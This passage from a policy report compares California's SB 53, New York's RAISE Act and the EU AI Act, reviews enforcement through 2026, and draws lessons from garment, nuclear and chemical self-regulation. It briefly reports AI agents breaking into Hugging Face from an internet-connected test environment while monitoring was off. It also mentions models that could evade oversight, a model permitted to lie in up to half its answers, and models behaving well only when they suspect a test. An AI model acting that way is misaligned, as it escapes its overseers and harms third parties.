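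| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| **Outside checks** | None required, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors | The same | The regulator can evaluate models; the Code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions |
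| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces it** | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

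### How California's law works

Under California's law, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company could evade oversight.

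With each new model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets or security details, but they must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban could be more useful than the framework duty, because it covers anything a developer says publicly about how it manages these risks.

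Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the section on penalties mentions only large developers. The computing threshold creates another gap. The committee acknowledged that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. If a large developer trained such a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not have to apply its framework to that model. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

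### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed its own, tougher bill in June 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that version required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026.

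MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, as California's had. The two laws also define a critical safety incident the same way, so most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably have fallen outside New York's law as well.

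The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nevertheless stronger than California's law in several ways. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when a developer determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California asks only how the developer approaches it. A developer that wants another reasonable schedule for its quarterly summaries can choose one itself in California but needs the new office's agreement in New York.

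That office may be the most important difference. Large developers pay for it through a yearly charge, so it should survive after public attention fades, and it can write regulations that require more reporting. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with the office. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus whatever the developer owes towards the office's costs. The office also has no stated power to test a model or choose an auditor, so it will learn a good deal about what developers claim but have few ways to check it.

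### What the European Union added

AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* lists the AI Act's four general duties for companies that offer general-purpose models. The companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties deals directly with catastrophic risk.

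The EU's safety duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning their abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. Its default threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can also consider other factors, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks.

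Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. In the United States, by contrast, a company that refused to sign the White House accord took on no duties.

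The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could require a report in Europe when neither state law would. It is less clear how far the EU rules apply to unreleased models.

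Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. As calculated earlier, a fine based on turnover deters a fast-growing company much more than a fixed fine does. The Act's better-known 7% ceiling on fines applies to practices it bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, not to breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

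The EU delayed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The package left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place. But according to ComplianceHub, companies have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

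### Enforcement up to December 2026

New York's law has not taken effect yet, so it has no enforcement record. The European Union's enforcement powers took effect days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, a coincidence that Soares (2026) noted at the time. The AI Office described technical discussions with developers, which it had already been holding for a year, as its "first tool of choice" and did not promise a rapid crackdown.

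Such discussions can fix a problem quickly and without a court case. But outsiders don't see what the AI Office asks for, so they can't tell whether it is getting real changes or being too patient. By early December, no developer of a general-purpose model was publicly known to have been fined, which is unsurprising after four months but would be more worrying after two years.

The Commission has already used another law against an AI product. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to examine the risks from its Grok tool.

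California has gone furthest. In August, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information. Cheng reported in *Rob Bonta* (2026) that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

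In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case also concerns deceptive safety claims. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

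Public nuisance, a much older legal idea than SB 53, covers conduct that interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. States have used it against companies that sold lead paint and opioids. It suits this case because the attorney general doesn't have to show that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. A court can also order a company to end a nuisance, whereas the penalty for breaking SB 53's rules for developers is a fine of at most $1 million. If California wins, the order could require monitoring that SB 53 doesn't.

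SB 53 could still help to prove deception, because it requires developers to publish detailed statements that investigators can compare with internal records. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February may have been an early chance to use the law directly. OpenAI may have broken the law if, as its critics say, it did not apply safeguards that its own framework required, and if it relied on that framework to comply with SB 53. But only the attorney general can sue over such a violation, so a watchdog that finds one can only publish its findings and file a complaint.

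The public cannot yet tell how often developers have reported incidents under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries starting in January 2027.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Enforcement would achieve little if the document being enforced contained only weak commitments. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system, and describes safeguards and how the company would respond to an incident.

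Anthropic already had a much more detailed document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but chose not to use it to comply with the law. Gallagher calls the new framework "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. To use invented examples, a court could apply the rule "We will not release a model at this level until outside testers have failed to break its filters," but almost any conduct would fit the description "At this level we consider a range of safeguards."

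Two months later, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to remove its promise to pause development. SB 53's procedure for changing a framework did not apply because the promise was not part of the legal document.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that a voluntary policy lets a company be ambitious and experimental, because a failed experiment isn't illegal. If every sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy had carried a possible penalty, lawyers would probably have removed many of them. When Anthropic published the framework, it praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The law also partly covers the voluntary policy, since a company that claimed to follow it while secretly ignoring it could break the ban on misleading statements.

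Anthropic also argued that SB 53 prevents companies from "quietly" abandoning their transparency commitments (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, 2025). That is correct, but a company can still abandon a safeguard openly.

The critics have the better argument about the law, whatever Anthropic's motives were. Suppose a framework contains 40 promises that a court could check, and a company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. On average it commits two violations a year, which could cost it $2 million in California. If it cuts the framework to four promises, the expected cost falls by 90%, to $200,000, but nobody is safer.

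Higher fines alone would give the company an even stronger reason to promise less. With a maximum of $600 million per violation, the longer framework would expose it to $1.2 billion a year and the shorter one to $120 million. A legislature that raises the penalty also needs to set a minimum for what the framework contains.

### How to close the gap

The EU's Code already goes further than the state laws in setting minimum content for safety frameworks. It names four risks that every signatory has to address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, shows what such a framework might look like for an imaginary developer.

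California could require developers to specify, for each risk, a threshold that an outsider could tell a model had crossed, the safeguard that would then apply, and what they will do if the safeguard isn't ready. This would leave the technical details out of the statute, which answers much of Dean Ball's objection that legislators can't keep up with the technology. But companies could still choose useless thresholds, as xAI did when it allowed a model to lie in up to half of its answers, so an outside body has to be able to reject a threshold as too weak.

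**External audit.** A law should include the audit clause that California deleted, but the auditor should also check whether the company's framework meets the minimum, and should be able to examine the models and records behind it. Otherwise a company with a thin framework could pass easily, as Gallagher points out about Anthropic. Anthropic has itself proposed federal testing for catastrophic risks and licences for evaluators.

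**Limits on weakening.** SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its rules, so it could arguably loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 10 March, and tell the public on 31 March. The simplest fix is to require companies to publish any weaker rule perhaps 60 days before it takes effect, and to let a regulator block the change during that time.

This limit will make developers hesitate to make ambitious promises, because they can't easily withdraw them later. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the limit only to the minimum content, so that companies remain free to experiment with anything stricter.

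The same package should also broaden the definition of an incident. New York's office might be able to start on this without a new law, since it can add reporting requirements by regulation. It might also be able to require advance notice of changes to frameworks, but it has no stated power to block those changes.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how California is implementing SB 53, points out that the state's decisions will affect other places too. New York has already copied most of the law's text, so it too requires no audits and lets companies weaken their frameworks.

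## When disasters produced binding rules in other industries

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether enforceable rules change what developers do. Researchers have had time to study how similar pressure affected garment brands after a disaster in 2013, nuclear operators after one in 1979 and chemical companies after one in 1984. The chemical companies chose a standard that no outsider could enforce, and their pollution fell no faster than at companies that never adopted it.

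### Clothing: the Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (Croucher, Houssart and colleagues, 2018) reports that an audit company working for a large North American brand had audited the building in both 2011 and 2012. Unions, consumer groups and labour campaigners pressured the Western brands that bought clothes from Bangladesh. The brands were vulnerable because their sales depended on shoppers' goodwill.

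Campaigners already had an agreement ready for the brands to sign. It had taken years of work, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two of the groups involved. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights*, published on Kluwer Arbitration Blog two days after the 2013 collapse, described a 2012 version that provided for binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal settles a dispute and courts can enforce its decision. Gap had contributed to the 2012 text but then refused to sign it, according to iPleaders, a legal education blog.

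Alford (2013) noted in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* that H&M, Marks & Spencer and Tesco had joined the Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety by 15 May, but Walmart and Gap had not. Three weeks was hardly enough time to negotiate such an agreement from scratch. More than 200 brands eventually signed it with two global union federations and their Bangladeshi affiliates. Some brands that refused joined the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also called its terms legally binding but gave outsiders much less power over the brands.

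| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Who ran it** | Unions and companies in equal numbers, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | The companies |
| **Inspections** | An independent chief inspector; the Accord published every report | Brands could choose the inspectors for their own suppliers, and companies decided what to publish |
| **Repairs** | Brands had to require repairs, pay prices that made them affordable, and drop suppliers that refused | Unions had no means of making a brand help to pay |
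| **Worker representation** | Unions shared control, and factories had to set up safety committees that included workers | No union involvement |
| **Arbitration** | Unions could bring a claim against a brand and enforce the result in its home country | Unions had no such right |

Under the Accord, a factory that refused repairs could lose its customers, and a brand that let its factories miss their deadlines could face arbitration. The Accord also had about $11 million a year and 94 engineers, who found problems that the brands' own audits had missed.

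The unions first used the arbitration clause in 2016. They accused two brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and to agree on prices that would let suppliers afford the work. By October 2016, none of one brand's known supplier factories had completed the repairs, and each still had at least one serious hazard, such as missing sprinklers or fire doors.

The brands tried to get the cases dismissed, arguing that the Accord's steering committee, which had to consider each complaint first, had never voted by a majority to allow arbitration. The unions and companies had equal votes on the committee, and the neutral chair had declined to cast one. In September 2017 the tribunal rejected the brands' argument. Accepting it would have let companies block almost any claim by voting together.

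Both brands then settled. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, plus $300,000 to a fund for workers in supply chains. IndustriALL, one of the two union federations, called this one of the largest payments a brand had made to fix dangers in its supply chain. The repair money was at most about $13,000 per factory, so filing the claim may have achieved more than the payment did. In the year after the unions filed it, one factory raised the share of repairs it had completed from about half to more than 90%.

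Enforcement was slow, however. The second brand settled 15 months after the unions filed their claim, and the unions relied on lawyers who worked for free, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal closed both cases without deciding whether the brands had broken the agreement. A revised Accord in 2018 added mediation as a cheaper first step and set The Hague as the legal seat for disputes. The original had named no seat, so if a brand had refused to take part, the unions might have had no court to turn to.

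Croucher and colleagues, who favour the Accord's model, conclude that the Accord greatly improved building safety, although many repairs were late and almost 10% of the factories received warnings or notices for lack of commitment. They compare the Accord's rules with the Alliance's, but not the two schemes' repair rates. The settlements show that the Accord could make a reluctant brand pay, but not how much safer Accord factories became than Alliance factories. The Accord has since become international and began work in Pakistan in 2023, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*.

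### Nuclear power: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) noted that it caused such lasting public concern that regulators had approved no new US nuclear plants since. In 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, because they realised that an event at one could affect them all. INPO's first chairman said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee".

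INPO judges plants against standards that the industry helped write, and it keeps the results private. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, describes INPO as a form of self-regulation through peer review, with ample authority to press members to change. An operator had good reason to take INPO's criticism seriously, because other operators' chief executives, insurers and the NRC might act on it.

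Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to its harsh private reviews and the involvement of chief executives from every US nuclear station. Executives find criticism harder to dismiss as ignorant when it comes from people who run the same kind of plant than when it comes from a newspaper.

Insurance added a financial reason to cooperate. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Devanney also cites the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant.

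Suppose 100 operators, each with one reactor, would split the $10 billion cost of an accident equally, and one of them could cut its reactor's yearly accident risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. This would save the industry an average of $5 million a year, but that operator's share of the savings would be only $50,000. Sharing the cost therefore weakens each operator's reason to be careful, while giving the others a reason to inspect its reactor.

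The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a nuclear plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees treats INPO as a surprising success, and in later work he called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

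US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident, and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. These figures measure reliability, which overlaps only partly with safety. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident and every operator joined INPO, which left researchers no non-members to compare them with.

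New companies may not feel the same shared danger. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place said it was important for newcomers to understand the industry's "social license", meaning public acceptance of its work. He added that INPO had communicated little with some of the companies designing new reactors, many of them very small ones.

### Chemicals: a promise without a penalty

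In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful ones suffered.

In 1989, the main US chemical trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had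 never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the Toxics Release Inventory, the same public data that had moved share prices. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. In simplified form, each plant's score was

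(actual emissions − expected emissions) ÷ standard deviation,

so a high score meant an unusually dirty plant.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and from 1990 to 1996 their average scores improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members' did. The difference was small, since the standard deviation of company scores was 0.8, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company. They therefore can't establish that the programme made pollution worse, but they found no sign that it helped. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that it would have made anyway.

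Companies chose whether to join the programme, which weakens this study. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting a plant's membership partly from the characteristics of its company's other plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a New Jersey plant might persuade the company to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member, even though that pressure had not directly affected pollution in Louisiana.

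A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership cancelled out three to four years of progress.

The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimate is imprecise, and a different method put that figure at only 0.66, but both suggest an improvement. A plausible reason is that preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and much of the work is getting managers to pay attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment and may bring no profit.

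Outsiders also struggled to check what members were doing. In 1992, a campaign group phoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005 the association required independent certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

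One likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices, so a company could have every required procedure and still pollute as much as before. Researchers describe the same problem in AI ethics, where it is called means-ends decoupling. By 2002, government rules also covered much of what the programme required, so certification may have added little.

Responsible Care seems to have been much better at protecting share prices. Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with plants in the same line of business. The average loss was 0.3% before Bhopal, 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and negligible after it began. Other changes over those years may explain part of the smaller losses, but members had also opened their plants to visitors and spent millions on advertising.

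The programme therefore appears to have relieved the pressure on companies without reducing their pollution. That is the worst form of forestalling, because the public loses a reason to demand a law and gets little in return. King worries that such programmes gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. The federal workplace safety agency adopted a binding standard for preventing chemical accidents in 1992, eight years after Bhopal.

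### Which conditions hold for AI companies

King compared several self-regulation programmes and concluded that they need credible sanctions, open information, outside verification and people who understand that information well enough to respond to it. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, explains that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. In the clothing case, having a legal text ready also helped.

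| Condition | Bangladesh Accord | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Yes | Yes, including shared accident costs | Yes | Partly |
| Outside verification | Yes, with public reports | Private peer inspection, with the NRC behind it | No independent certification | Partly |
| Credible sanction | Arbitration for brands, lost customers for factories | Trouble with insurers or the NRC | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | In the EU on paper, weakly in US states |
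| Ready legal text | Yes | The NRC already had the power to act | No, the companies wrote their own code | Yes |

Chemical companies had a shared fate, as nuclear operators did, so a shared fate is clearly not enough on its own to produce binding rules. It gives an industry a reason to act together, but improving its image may be cheaper than improving its conduct. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but they also compete for customers, so one company's accident may help its rivals. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition among nuclear operators. No law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, although the jointly owned insurer that Trout proposes would have that effect.

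King and Lenox argue that enforcement needs "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to investigate a company. INPO could use experienced nuclear operators as inspectors because there were few commercial secrets for them to take back to their employers. An AI developer would be reckless to show an unreleased model to a rival's engineers, so it needs inspectors from government or from organisations such as METR. The evaluators inside Anthropic come close to being informed outsiders. The auditors in the White House agreement are more like the Alliance's inspectors, because the companies choose them.

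AI companies differ most from the successful cases in whether anyone can credibly punish them for breaking their commitments. The brands signed the Accord with unions that had the right to enforce it and wanted to, whereas the companies that signed the White House agreement gave nobody that right. A developer could still sign a contract allowing a body that represents its staff to take it to arbitration for breaking its safety framework. An industry association would find it harder to punish its members, because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

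The US government can also put pressure on AI companies through the threat of intervention, as its action against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. But INPO's members knew which standards they had to meet to stay out of trouble, whereas the government has kept its framework for AI private.

After an AI disaster, legislators could copy text from the EU's Code of Practice, two published state laws or several bills in Congress. But the Accord was strong because campaigners had put arbitration into its text before the disaster that prompted it. If an AI disaster happened next month, a hurried Congress might copy California's law, including its small fines and lack of audits. Campaigners therefore have good reason to improve the existing drafts now.

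### Whether AI needs its own disaster

One objection to these comparisons is that AI has had no disaster comparable to Rana Plaza. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and a photograph of a compromised server is much less powerful than one of a collapsed building. The clothing case supports this objection. Earlier accidents had killed hundreds of garment workers in Bangladesh, and the 2012 text was available, but most brands signed only after more than 1,100 people died in a single collapse.

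The number of deaths in a disaster does not determine how strong the resulting standard is. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet the US nuclear industry set up INPO, its own safety body, within the year. After Bhopal killed thousands, US chemical companies adopted a much weaker standard. Bhopal was far from most Americans, which may have reduced the pressure on those companies. A near miss can be enough to produce a strong standard if companies expect the next accident to seriously harm them and a regulator can already stop them from operating. California also passed SB 53, an AI safety law, without a disaster, though in a weakened form.

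The lack of agreed measurements is a more serious problem. Anyone can see whether a factory has a fire door, and chemical companies report their emissions in pounds, but researchers have no accepted unit for how safe an AI model is. There are also too few AI developers to judge their safety by counting accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents over 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year). At the same rate, six AI developers together would have fewer than one accident in ten years, which is too few to tell whether a developer without accidents was careful or lucky.

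But Responsible Care failed to cut pollution in one of the best-measured industries in the United States. Good data allowed researchers to discover the failure, but penalizing companies for it would have required more than data. INPO needed public statistics less because it relied on expert reviews of how each plant was run.

Several causes of the 2026 incidents were also easy to check. An inspector could have checked whether a test environment was connected to the internet, whether OpenAI had switched on its monitoring, and whether anyone was reading the logs. A binding standard could start with those items, much as the Accord's engineers started with alarms, exits and sprinklers. Such checks would not catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. For that, regulators would have to rely on expert judgement until researchers develop better measurements.
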